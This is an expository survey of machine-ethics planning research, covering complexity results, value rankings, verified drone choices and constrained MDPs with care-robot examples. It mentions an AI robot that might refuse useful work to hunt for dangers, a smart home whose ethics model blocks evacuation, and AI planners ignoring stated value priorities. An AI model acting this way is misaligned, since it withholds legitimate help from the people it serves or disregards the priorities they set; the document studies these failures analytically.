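Computer scientists generally call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates the idea with a salad bar. Picking every ingredient that tastes good by itself requires judging each one only once. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious and still be disgusting together. Finding the best combination by trying them all means trying 2ⁿ − 1 salads for n ingredients. With 30 ingredients and one second per salad, that takes about 34 years.

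For the deontological check, the program looks up the value of each action once, so the time required grows in proportion to the length of the plan.

Under the do-no-harm check, a plan is impermissible if some selection of its actions avoids the harm. A computer can confirm that a given selection does so quickly, by rerunning the plan. To prove the plan permissible, it has to rule out every selection, and a plan with n actions has 2ⁿ of them. Lindner and colleagues prove that this check is co-NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose "no" answers have quickly checkable proofs. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for such problems. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a plan in which each early step stands for a statement, which is true if the robot performs the step and false if it skips it. The robot could have avoided the harm only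 if some combination of true and false solves the puzzle, so a fast check for harm would also solve logic puzzles quickly.

The do-no-instrumental-harm principle is also co-NP-complete, because the program has to try different selections of effects. The principle of double effect is just as hard to check because it includes the same test of whether harm is used as a means, although its other conditions are quick to check.

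The utilitarian and Asimovian principles compare the plan with every other plan the robot could have followed. Both checks are as hard as planning itself. They are PSPACE-complete, so a computer can do them with a reasonable amount of memory but may need an enormous amount of time. If failing to reach the goal of any planning problem counts as a harm, the Asimovian principle permits doing nothing only if no plan reaches the goal. A program that can judge whether doing nothing is permissible can therefore also tell whether the planning problem has a solution.

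Stenseke concludes from such results that perfect moral machines are impossible. That conclusion concerns the worst case, and many plans are short. The plan in which Ben's tablet is stolen has four actions, so there are only 16 possible selections of actions. Benninger's tests better show when computing time matters. They use Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing crates, with a cat that dies if the player or a crate moves onto its square and a train that crashes if a crate is on the track. In one puzzle, an ordinary planner found a plan with a cost of 5 that killed the cat. The permissible plan had a cost of 22. Three of Benninger's five moral planners found it in under a second, and the other two ran out of time after an hour.

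Benninger then added a train crash that the player could not prevent. The permissible plan still had a cost of 22, but now only two of the planners finished, after 12 to 14 minutes. The original final state contained no harm, so there was nothing to check. Now the planner had to try up to 4,194,304 selections of actions to delete to establish that the player had not caused the crash. The check is slowest when harm has occurred that the robot did not cause. A plan that did cause harm is usually much quicker to judge, because deleting all its actions at once often shows that it was responsible.

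### A cheaper check for harm

A planner can avoid most of this work by asking a narrower question. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, imagine a software robot whose user wants less than 90% of a disk in use. It deletes irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up. They propose two kinds of constraint to prevent this:

- A "dont-disturb" constraint names a condition that no action may make false, such as that every file is either on the disk or on a backup tape. It takes priority over the user's goal.
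- A "restore" constraint requires only that the condition holds again at the end, for example that the robot recompresses any files it has uncompressed. The user's goal takes priority over it.

Whenever the planner considers a new action, it compares the action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint. If they conflict, it looks for a repair, such as copying the file to tape first, or else rejects the action. Each comparison takes polynomial time, but the constraints can still lengthen the search for a plan.

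The method is fast because it checks only the direct effects of the robot's own actions. Weld and Etzioni assume that nothing else changes the world. A constraint against killing would not stop the robot from pulling a lever that sends a trolley towards someone, because pulling the lever does not directly kill anyone.

The two approaches also differ on temporary harm. Suppose the robot takes Ben's tablet and later puts Anna's on his tray. A dont-disturb constraint on the tray forbids this. The do-no-harm principle permits it because the tray is full in the final state, so taking a tablet and replacing it counts as no worse than never taking it. To fix this, Lindner and colleagues suggest adding a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true forever.

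Weld and Etzioni left the second half of Asimov's law, the duty to prevent harm, largely unsolved. A robot with that duty might tidy away things that people were still using, or refuse useful work to spend all its time looking for dangers.

### What the modeller supplies

People have to specify what is bad, because none of these methods can determine it. The deontological principle forbids pushing the man because a modeller wrote u(push) = −1. Newer systems still depend on people in this way. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make a series of moral decisions, uses moral rankings written by its designers, and in *Principles2Plan* (2025) a language model drafts ethical rules that users then review.

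But a machine can forbid pushing without being given "pushing is wrong" as an input. If u(push) were 0, the deontological principle would permit the push, while double effect would still forbid it, because the man's death is a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's simulation had no rule against pushing. It assigned a value only to deaths, −1 each, and had two people on the main track. Pulling the lever passed every condition they checked, while pushing the man failed only the ban on using harm as a means.

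This verdict, however, depends on how the modeller divides up the facts. In Lindner and colleagues' model, the push has a single effect, that the man is dead on the track. A modeller could just as well write two effects, that he is on the track and that he is dead. His body stops the trolley whether or not he dies, so if the program deletes only the death, the five are still safe. His death is then no longer a means, and do-no-instrumental-harm permits the push. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's logic avoids the problem in this case because it removes the man himself, not just a fact about him, but they describe their definition of means as "far from perfect".

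The same thing happens with Ben's tablet. With the values given earlier, the theft meets every condition of double effect. No action is bad in itself, the goal is good, and the final value is 5 − 1 = 4. Deleting the fact that Ben's tray is empty leaves the tablet in the robot's gripper, so Anna still gets it. Leaving Ben without his tablet therefore counts as a side effect of treating Anna under this definition.

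Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe the opposite error in a smart home that used double effect. If a fire broke out in the dark, the home was supposed to turn on the lights and evacuate people. The model assigned a value of 10 to people being safe and −1 to the lights being on, since they use electricity. Because people needed the lights to see their way out, the lights counted as a bad means to a good end, which double effect forbids, and the home would not evacuate anyone.

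Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on. That would solve the problem, but a modeller could excuse pushing the man in the same way, by separating the harm from the useful fact that comes with it. The modeller needs an independent reason to make the split in one case and not the other, and the definitions don't provide one.

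Each line of the smart home's model looked sensible, so Dennis and Fisher doubt that approval from the people affected is enough to show that such a system is correct. They recommend also checking the system against particular scenarios, such as whether the home evacuates in every fire, whatever the time of day. These checks catch bad verdicts only in scenarios that somebody has thought of.

### Explaining a verdict

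A defender of the approach can grant that people supply the values but point out that the program applies them to plans nobody has judged before and can give reasons that people can check. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) shows how to extract such a reason, for example that a plan is impermissible because lying is bad, from the formula for a principle.

*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) extends this with a program that explains why a plan is impermissible. If the second and third actions of a plan are both bad, either one is enough to make the plan impermissible under the deontological principle. The program can name one of them as a reason, or list both to show what the robot would have to change. A user can also ask why the robot did one thing rather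 than another. The program then looks for a permissible plan that includes the alternative. If there is none, it finds an impermissible one and explains what is wrong with it.

Their do-no-harm test is simpler than the one based on deletion. A plan causes a bad fact if the fact holds at the end and is an effect of one of the plan's actions. This avoids trying every possible deletion, but the modeller has to write delayed harm into the action itself. In their trolley model, for instance, pulling the lever directly makes it true that one person will die.

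Krarup and colleagues tested the explanations in an online study of 300 people. They analysed the answers of 245, leaving out anyone who took less than 3 minutes or more than 30. Each participant read about the lever case and saw a robot's verdict on it with one of six explanations. These used the deontological, utilitarian or do-no-harm principle, and either covered only pulling the lever or compared it with doing nothing. Participants then read about the footbridge and rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four judgements, regardless of their own views.

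Their predictions depended strongly on the principle (p < 0.0001). People who read the utilitarian explanation thought the robot was more likely to approve of pushing the man, and less likely to approve of refraining, than people who read either of the other explanations. Explanations that compared both options generally had a somewhat larger effect, but the difference was not statistically significant.

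So people can pick up a robot's principle from one short explanation and apply it to a new case. It is less clear how much the explanations helped, because every group received one. The study also used only one pair of famous dilemmas, each involving a single action rather than a plan with 22 steps.

The deontological group's success also depended on the participants' own moral assumptions. The robot explained that pulling a lever is not inherently bad, but it did not mention pushing people. Participants who predicted that it would forbid the push had to assume that pushing someone is inherently bad, and they were right because they agreed with the modeller. People disagree much more about whether a care robot may lie to a confused resident to calm her down, so an explanation of this kind would not help her family predict what the robot would do.

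## What should a planner do when its values conflict?

A confused resident asks the care robot for her husband, who died years ago. The robot must not lie to her and must keep her calm, but every honest plan upsets her. Grandi and colleagues call this a moral conflict, which in their LTLf framework occurs when no plan of any length satisfies all of a robot's values. The values need not be moral in the ordinary sense. They can include "do not leave doors open" as well as "do not harm humans."

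Some conflicts depend on the situation. If the dispensary is locked, the care robot can't both treat Anna and leave Ben's tablet alone, but the conflict disappears when somebody unlocks the door. Other conflicts come from the robot's own limits. A robot with noisy motors can't both patrol and keep silent, whatever situation it starts in. Some values also contradict each other for any robot, such as "always keep the door open" and "close the door at some point".

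### Giving up as little as possible

One response is to drop values until some plan satisfies the rest. Grandi and colleagues call the reduced problem a contraction. But every plan produces a contraction, because one can keep the values it happens to satisfy and drop the others. A robot that lied to the resident and also left her door open would have found one. They therefore look for minimal contractions, which they define in two ways:

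- **Qualitative:** no other contraction keeps all the same values and at least one more.
- **Quantitative:** no other contraction keeps a larger number of values.

Neither definition is enough. Suppose a robot has only two values, not killing humans and not leaving the door open, and can satisfy only one of them. Killing someone and shutting the door is then minimal under both definitions.

Grandi and colleagues resolve conflicts by sorting the values into sets Ω₁, Ω₂ and so on, in order of priority. To compare two plans, the planner first checks which values in Ω₁ each satisfies. If one plan satisfies all the values the other does and at least one more, the planner prefers it. If they satisfy the same values, the planner moves on to Ω₂. This is a lexicographic ordering, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

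If each of two plans satisfies a value in Ω₁ that the other violates, this ordering can't compare them, regardless of which lower-priority values they satisfy. A second version counts the satisfied values in each set, so it can compare any two plans, but only by treating all values in a set as equally important.

### The blood-delivery robot

The robot's own goals also need a place in the ranking, which Grandi and colleagues set with a number μ, the robot's "degree of morality". With two sets of values, the goals come first if μ = 1, between the two sets if μ = 2, and last if μ = 3.

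In their example, a robot delivering blood in a hospital finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move and then wait, which delays the delivery. It can also sound an air-horn, which clears the way at once but annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. The robot has these values and goals:

- Ω₁: never do anything dangerous, G ¬dangerous
- Ω₂: never annoy anyone, G ¬annoyed
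- Goals: reach the destination, F destination, and reach it without delay, F(destination ∧ ¬delayed)

Far from the theatre, asking and sounding the horn each fail to satisfy only one value, because asking causes a delay and the horn annoys people. The planner uses the degree of morality to choose between them.

| Where the robot is | μ = 3 | μ = 2 | μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the theatre | Ask | Horn | Horn |
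| Near the theatre | Ask | Ask | Horn |

For a routine delivery, μ is 3 and the robot asks. For an urgent delivery to an operation in progress, Grandi and colleagues lower μ to 2, and the robot uses the horn. Near the theatre it still asks, because safety outranks its goals. At μ = 1, it would sound the horn even outside the theatre to save time, so the researchers restrict μ to 2 or 3 for this robot.

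It is odd to treat hurrying blood to a patient as a lower degree of morality, since the patient's need is itself a moral reason. Suppose the designer instead moved "reach the destination without delay" into Ω₁ whenever a delivery was urgent. Far from the theatre, the robot would still use the horn. Near the theatre, asking would be safe but slow, and the horn would be fast but dangerous, so the first ordering couldn't compare them. Under the counting version, each option would satisfy one value in Ω₁, so the choice would depend on Ω₂, where asking wins because it annoys nobody. Even if that choice were right, the robot would have made it to avoid annoying people, which hardly matters when a patient is bleeding.

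The example also assumes that the person moves when asked. *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, by Grandi, Lorini and Parker, extends the method to settings where the result depends on other agents. Optimistic and pessimistic planners can then rank the same plans differently. Two further criteria are based on what the agent can expect to be responsible for.

A program can compare two plans in polynomial time by simulating both and checking each value against the resulting histories. But detecting a moral conflict is PSPACE-complete, like planning itself, because a robot whose only value is to reach a certain goal faces a conflict exactly when no plan reaches it. Confirming that no better plan exists, even among plans up to a fixed length, is also PSPACE-complete. A robot may therefore be able to show that its plan is better than any alternative a nurse suggests, without being able to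 rule out a better one that nobody has thought of.

### When the stored plans run out

An agent can avoid much of this work by ranking plans only when its usual ones fail. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built a BDI agent of this kind to control an unmanned aircraft. Its stored plans follow the Rules of the Air, the regulations for pilots, and it treats them as ethical by assumption. If no stored plan applies, or one has been tried and failed, the agent requests new plans from an external planner. The planner lists the ethical concerns each new plan might violate.

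The agent ranks these concerns by seriousness and chooses the plan whose worst violation is least serious. If two plans tie on their worst violation, it compares the next worst. In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and has no safe landing site. The numbers show how serious each violation is, with 5 the worst.

| Landing site | Concerns at risk |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
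| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The agent chooses the road. Landing on either the road or the power lines risks a violation ranked 4, but the power lines also risk one ranked 3. If the road were closed, the agent would choose the power lines over the people. Adding up the ranks as penalties would reverse that choice, because the power lines total 10 and the people only 7. A designer could fix this by making each penalty larger than all the lower ones combined. With penalties of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the power lines would total 15 and the people 18.

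The ranking can change with the phase of the flight. In their general list, Dennis and colleagues rank damage to property as less serious than damage to the aircraft, but when the brakes fail on the runway, they rank hitting airport hardware as more serious. The agent turns left over the runway lights because a member of staff is on the right and a manned aircraft is straight ahead.

The researchers formally verified the agent's choices in a third scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the other aircraft keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans:

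- Turn left, which breaks the rule about turning right (2).
- Make an emergency landing, which risks breaking the low-flying rule (2) and hitting objects on the ground (3) or another aircraft (4).
- Return to base, which risks hitting another aircraft (4).

The agent turns left, and if that fails too, it returns to base. Dennis and colleagues ran a model checker on the agent's program and let the other aircraft appear or disappear at any moment, so the plans could succeed or fail in every possible order. They proved four properties, one for each concern, which together show that if the agent's chosen plan violates a concern, every plan it has not yet tried violates one at least as serious. Each proof took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

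This result means that the agent acts unethically only if, "to the best of its beliefs", it has no more ethical plan. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) include that qualification in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, but the usual summary omits it. The agent has only the plans that the external planner returns and the violations it lists. If the planner does not account for people in a field, the agent may land on them without breaking any of the properties. The prototype had no general planner; the researchers wrote the plans for each scenario by hand.

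The four properties are also slightly weaker than the summary. They would still hold if, after the left turn failed, the agent chose the emergency landing over the return to base. Both plans risk hitting an aircraft, so their worst violations are equal, but the landing adds two lesser violations. Dennis and colleagues say that more properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option.

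Such a proof does not show that the ranking is right. Dennis and Fisher checked that separately for an emergency landing by trying every combination of four possible sites and confirming, for example, that the aircraft used a road only if no empty field was available. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends the same kind of agent and the same model checker, and suggests translating the verified properties into plain language so that people without formal training can check them.

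The drawback of using ethics only as a fallback is that the agent never ranks its ordinary plans by how ethical they are. The careless rule that sends the care robot to the nearest tablet would work, so the robot would never request a more ethical plan.

### Defending a plan with reasons

A ranking compares plans by what they satisfy or violate. Another approach is to raise objections to each plan and see whether it has an answer. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2019), in *Argumentation-based Reasoning about Plans, Maintenance Goals and Norms*, construct a set of arguments for every candidate plan. One argument is for carrying out the plan. There is also an argument for each goal that at least one plan could achieve, and one for each norm that the plan brings into force. These arguments can attack one another:

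- A goal attacks the plan if the plan fails to achieve it.
- A norm attacks the plan if the plan violates it.
- Two goals, two norms, or a goal and a norm attack each other if the agent can't satisfy both.

An attack fails if the agent prefers the argument under attack to the attacker. The program looks for sets of arguments that contain no internal conflict, defeat every outside attacker and can't be made larger. A plan is justified if it belongs to at least one such set. A plan that breaks a norm is therefore justified only if it has a defence, such as achieving a goal that conflicts with the norm.

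They extend their earthquake example by setting times for the agent's goals. One is to run a hospital, which needs medics, water and medicine from time 5 to time 8. The other is to have a camp for survivors ready at time 15. Besides its duty to stop contaminated water, the agent faces two bans. It must not build a shelter within 3 time units of detecting a shock, and it must not stop the water within 3 units of building a shelter. They compare four plans.

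| Plan | Goals achieved | Norms violated |
|---|---|---|
| A | Hospital and camp | Ban on stopping the water |
| B | Hospital and camp | Duty to stop the water; ban on stopping it |
| C | Camp | None |
| D | Camp | Duty to stop the water; ban on stopping it |

When the agent has no preferences between goals and norms, Shams and colleagues find that plans A, B and C are justified and D is not. Their method then compares the justified plans by goals first and norms second. A and B rank above C because they achieve more goals, and A ranks above B because it violates fewer norms. But if the agent prefers the ban on stopping the water to the hospital, only C remains justified.

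Putting goals first resembles a degree of morality of 1, except that the method compares only justified plans this way. A designer can reverse the order. The method also works when preferences cover only some goals and norms. If there are too few preferences to compare the plans, it counts goals and violations instead.

With this approach, a person can ask why a plan broke a norm or missed a goal and get a specific answer, but the answer can be wrong. In the earthquake example, plan C is defended for giving up the hospital goal on the grounds that it conflicts with the duty to stop contaminated water. But in plan C the water runs until time 9, after the hospital has finished with it. The hospital goal fails because nobody starts fetching the medicine until time 13. By the paper's own definition of conflict, which takes timing into account, the duty and the goal do not conflict in this plan,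 so the defense mistakes a delay in fetching medicine for a difficult choice.

### How strict should a ranking be?

Rankings make a planner's choices easier to explain. As Grandi and colleagues point out, whenever a lexicographic ordering ranks one plan above another, the difference comes down to a single value or set of values. For example, the blood-delivery robot asked the person to move because the horn would have annoyed people. With a weighted sum, the explanation is that one plan had a lower total than the other, and every weight contributed to those totals.

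Researchers at Iowa State University and ETH Zurich make a similar case for rulebooks, a framework for ranking the rules that a robot or driverless car should follow. They argue that engineers and courts could check after a crash whether a car had followed its stated priorities, as Oxford (2026) reports in *Iowa State Researchers Develop Priority-Ranking Framework To Guide Robot Rule Conflicts*. Ranking also helps when every plan breaks a hard constraint. If a car will hurt someone whether it brakes or swerves, a ranking can still identify the less harmful plan.

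But strict rankings fit badly with values that a plan can satisfy to different degrees, as Grandi and colleagues acknowledge. Their formulas are either true or false. Once the robot has sounded its horn, G ¬annoyed is false for the rest of the plan, so that value gives the robot no reason to avoid sounding the horn at everyone else in the corridor. The unmanned aircraft has the same problem because Dennis and colleagues consider only whether a plan violates a concern, so breaking one runway light counts the same as breaking twenty.

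Rulebooks avoid this by measuring how badly each rule is broken, with 0 for full compliance, but this creates a different problem. Suppose patient safety ranks above speed, and two routes have danger scores of 0.0002 and 0.0001. Under a strict ranking, the planner picks the second route even if it takes an hour longer, because any gain on the higher rule outweighs any loss on the lower one.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) handles such cases by giving each rule a threshold. A plan's score for a rule is max{ρ − γ, 0}, where ρ is the plan's risk under that rule and γ is the threshold. With a threshold of 0.001, both routes score 0 for safety, so the planner chooses the faster one. But the problem remains above the threshold. If the danger scores were 0.0012 and 0.0011, the planner would again choose the slower route, however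 late it arrived. The designer also has to choose every threshold, which involves some of the same guesswork as choosing weights.

A rulebook can also be less strict by giving two rules equal rank or leaving them unranked relative to each other. For example, Wongpiromsarn says that rules for the safety of property and the safety of animals may not be comparable. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats weighted sums as the special case in which all rules have equal rank. According to Oxford, regulators could set the highest-ranked rules and let manufacturers add their own below them.

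Small changes in how a planner ranks its values can have large effects. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) describes a car that can't avoid a collision. The car takes one path if it gives equal priority to avoiding collisions that are its own fault and those caused by a third party, and a different path if it gives higher priority to avoiding those that are its own fault.

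The right ranking may also depend on the situation, as it did for the urgent blood delivery and the aircraft on the runway. In *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025) infer from an expert's movements which ranking applies where. For each ranking, their algorithm computes a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state. It then combines these into one policy that doesn't send the robot round in circles. They tested it in simulation and on a mobile robot. A hospital robot using this method might learn when to put speed before politeness, without anyone adjusting its degree of morality.

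Stating a ranking doesn't guarantee that a robot will follow it. Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *RobotValues*, tested AI models as planners for household robots in 8,000 scenarios. Each scenario had a generated picture of a home and several actions that favoured different values, such as efficiency or a person's autonomy. When the prompt told the models to prioritise values that went against their usual choices, they picked the wrong action 80% of the time on average. A lexicographic planner can't ignore its ranking, because it compares plans by that ranking. But someone has to define in advance what counts as annoying or dangerous, whereas the models in this test had to judge that from a picture.

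## How can a robot plan ethically when outcomes are uncertain?

Plans are harder to rank when their outcomes are uncertain, as they usually are in a care home. The care robot's gripper may miss the tablet, a resident may step into its path, and a patient who has to wait may come to harm. The planner then has to compare the chances of different outcomes, and someone has to decide how large a chance of doing wrong is acceptable.

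### Policies instead of plans

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such a situation with a set of states, a set of actions and two functions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step, which can be negative. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

A fixed sequence of actions is a poor solution to an MDP, because the robot would set off for Anna's room even if its gripper had closed on nothing. The solution is instead a policy, π, which gives an action for every state. Suppose the gripper picks up the tablet 80% of the time and each attempt takes a minute. Under the policy "if the gripper is empty, try again", the expected reward V satisfies V = −1 + 0.2V, because after one minute there is a 20% chance that the robot is back where it started. So V = −1.25,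 or a minute and a quarter on average. The best policy for a whole MDP satisfies an equation of the same form in every state:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states. If γ is below 1, later rewards count for less.

### What expected utility gets wrong

The simplest way to make such a planner ethical is to put a number on moral harm, include it in the reward and maximise the expected total. Suppose a short cut through the lounge saves the robot two minutes but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of knocking a resident over. If the designer sets the penalty for that at 1,000 minutes, the expected penalty is one minute, so the robot takes the short cut. As with the penalty on Ben's tablet, raising the number only makes the robot accept a longer detour. Here, a grave harm also counts for little in the total when its probability is small.

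A single scale also forces comparisons that few people would accept. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) points out that if an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) borrows an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a choice between an apple and a coin toss for a free holiday in Hawaii. Most people would toss the coin, which also maximises expected utility. But if the holiday is worth a fixed number of apples, say 10,000, the coin toss is worth 5,000, and anyone maximising expected utility has to take the apples when offered more than that. Kolker and colleagues doubt that apples and holidays can be compared in this way.

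An absolute ban on actions that might break a rule doesn't work either, because a robot could hardly move without some chance of bumping into somebody. Banning only actions whose chance of breaking a rule exceeds some threshold would let it move, but someone has to choose the threshold. If the threshold rises with the benefit of the action, the ban turns back into a sum of harms and benefits.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object to rating actions with a single number because it leaves room for only one respect in which an action can be good or bad, whereas philosophers usually take reasons to come in different kinds. They also discuss "Cake or Death", an example from Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016). An agent is unsure whether the ethical thing is to bake people a cake, with a reward of 1, or to kill three people, with a reward of 3.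 The policy with the highest expected reward, which Abel and colleagues call sensible, is to ask somebody first and then do whatever the answer favours, even if that means killing three people.

### Maximising within a moral limit

In 2021, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, proposed keeping ethics out of the reward. The reward covers only the task. A separate moral principle, ρ, takes a whole policy and returns "moral" or "immoral", and the planner solves:

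maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π)

They call this kind of system an ethically compliant autonomous system. Because ρ evaluates the whole policy, it can account for an action's later consequences. Earlier "ethical governors" checked only the action the robot was about to take.

One version of ρ takes its name from divine command theory, on which an act is wrong if a god forbids it. Here the designer supplies a set F of forbidden states, and a policy passes if it never risks entering one:

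T(s, π(s), f) = 0 for every state s and every f in F

Another follows the philosopher W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which can conflict and outweigh one another. The designer lists the duties, sets a penalty φ(δ, s) for neglecting duty δ in state s, and sets a tolerance τ. A policy passes if its expected total penalty is within the tolerance:

Σ d(s) J(s) ≤ τ, where J(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s′) [Σ φ(δ, s′) + J(s′)]

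Here d(s) is the probability of starting in s, J(s) is the expected penalty from s onwards, and the inner sum covers the duties the robot neglects in s′. In a third version, the robot copies a moral exemplar.

The planner solves for μ(s, a), the expected (discounted) number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. The reward and both moral conditions are linear in these numbers, so a standard linear-programming solver finds the best permitted policy.

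Complying with a moral principle usually lowers the value of the best policy a robot can follow. Svegliato and colleagues define the price of morality as the largest difference, over all states, between the value of the best policy and the value of the best moral policy. They measured this price on three simulated drives across a small city with speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 mph. On each road the car met light pedestrian traffic with probability 0.8 and heavy traffic with probability 0.2. It then chose to drive 10 mph below the limit, at the limit or 10 mph above it. With no moral principle, the car took the shortest route and always sped. The table gives the price of morality as a percentage of the value of that unconstrained policy.

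| Moral principle | Drive 1 | Drive 2 | Drive 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid speeding | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Also forbid driving at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |

The car had two duties, to drive carefully around pedestrians and not to crawl along empty roads. With a tolerance of 9, it chose at random whether to speed on the first road, and drove more carefully afterwards. The tolerance permits a certain amount of wrongdoing, and the planner uses it where it saves the most time. Because the limit applies to an expected total, a policy with a tiny chance of something terrible can pass as easily as one with frequent small lapses, a fault it shares with expected utility.

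Seven experts in planning and robotics then tried the approach. They had to keep a car from driving too fast for the pedestrian traffic more than once per trip on average, and from ever speeding when that traffic was heavy. Each expert did this once by changing the reward function and once by filling in the duties and tolerance, in random order. Every policy made with duties and a tolerance was optimal and used exactly the one permitted violation. Most of the reward-function policies were either too slow or broke the requirements. Filling in the duties and tolerance took 24 minutes on average, while changing the reward function took 45. These results support specifying the ethics separately from the task, but only seven people took part, and the requirement was already stated as an allowance, which is what the framework's tolerance expresses.

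Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error, also uses limits of this kind. *MoralityGym* sets out the general form, a constrained MDP, in which the expected total of each cost must stay below its own bound. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a formula of deontic logic as the limit. Their method reaches a local maximum, so a better permitted policy may exist. A designer can also keep a single reward and choose its weights. In what Dargasz calls "ethical environments", the designer gives the moral reward the smallest weight that guarantees that the best policy overall is also morally best. The guarantee holds only if the agent learns that policy closely enough.

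### When no policy is permitted

Suppose the designer forbids every state in which a tablet is on the floor. If the gripper might slip whatever the robot does, every action the robot takes while holding a tablet has some chance of leading to a forbidden state. No policy satisfies the rule, so the planner returns nothing.

Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, regard this as useful because it makes developers consider whether a robot should be doing the job at all. They tested principles that consider other people's interests, using the example of a car that has right of way where two lanes merge and can either let another car in or keep going. The utilitarian principle requires the action that is best for all drivers together, within a tolerance, so at least one policy always satisfies it. Their version of the Golden Rule requires that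 no driver's expected value falls by more than the tolerance, and sometimes no policy satisfies it.

When Nashed and colleagues added a risk of accidents, the Golden Rule permitted no policy at tolerances below 0.5. At 0.5 and above, the planner's policy was always to keep going, the same as with no moral principle. A developer who loosened the tolerance until the planner returned a policy would therefore get the amoral one, labeled as compliant with the Golden Rule. When no policy is permitted, stopping to rethink is an option only before the robot is on the road.

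### Least harm first

A planner can avoid returning nothing by ranking policies instead of passing or failing them. Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, label each step of a policy with the values it promotes or demotes. The planner first keeps the policies with the least harm, and then picks the one among them that does the most good. It scores harm as:

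harm caused − harm repaired + ε × harm repaired, with ε between 0 and 1

In their example, one policy causes 2 units of harm and 3 of good. A second causes 2 units of each but repairs 1 unit of the harm, and a third causes 1 unit of harm and 2 of good. The policies' harm scores are 2, 1 + ε and 1, so the third is preferred because its score is lowest. The small extra term, ε, stops a robot from doing harm freely and repairing it later. Applied to Ben's tablet, with one unit of harm for the theft, the scores are 0 for honesty, ε for amends and 1 for theft, which is the order the home's norm requires.

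When outcomes are uncertain, however, two policies will rarely have exactly the same expected harm, so the good they do will rarely affect the choice between them, which is the usual drawback of a strict ranking.

### Looking back from each outcome

Hansson's own proposal, hypothetical retrospection, is to imagine every way a decision could turn out and judge the decision by looking back from each outcome. Someone who tosses the coin and loses gets neither the apple nor the holiday, but can still defend the choice because the chance was worth taking. Someone who takes the apple can't defend passing up that chance, so tossing the coin is the better choice. "Regret" here means that the decision was flawed given what the agent knew at the time, regardless of how anyone feels about it.

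The 2025 paper by Kolker and colleagues turns this into a planner that can apply several moral theories at once. It first discards every policy that is no better than some other policy on any count and worse on at least one. For each remaining policy, it lists the possible histories, meaning the courses of events that could follow. Each history gives an argument that the policy was right. An argument from another policy attacks it if the answer to both of these critical questions is yes:

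1. Did this history violate the moral theory when the other policy's history did not?
2. Was this policy expected to violate the theory more than the other policy?

For utilitarianism, a violation means less utility, and answering the second question means comparing expected utilities. Because of the second question, a choice isn't regrettable just because it turned out badly.

A policy's non-acceptability is the sum of its histories' probabilities, each multiplied by the number of attacks on that history. The planner picks the policy with the lowest total, so it always returns a policy. Stakeholders can also rank the theories. An attack then fails if a higher-ranked theory favours the policy under attack.

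### The lost insulin

Kolker and colleagues apply this to a case from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but Hal does not have permission to take it. His next delivery is two hours away, and he has a 0.6 chance of dying each hour he waits. Each death counts as −10.

| Policy | What happens | Probability | Utility | Utilitarian attack | Attack from a ban on theft |
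|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Hal survives | 0.16 | 0 | No | No |
| Wait | Hal dies in the second hour | 0.24 | −10 | Yes | No |
| Wait | Hal dies in the first hour | 0.60 | −10 | Yes | No |
| Steal | Both live | 0.60 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Steal | Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 | No | Yes |
| Steal | Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 | No | Yes |
| Steal | Both die | 0.10 | −20 | No | Yes |

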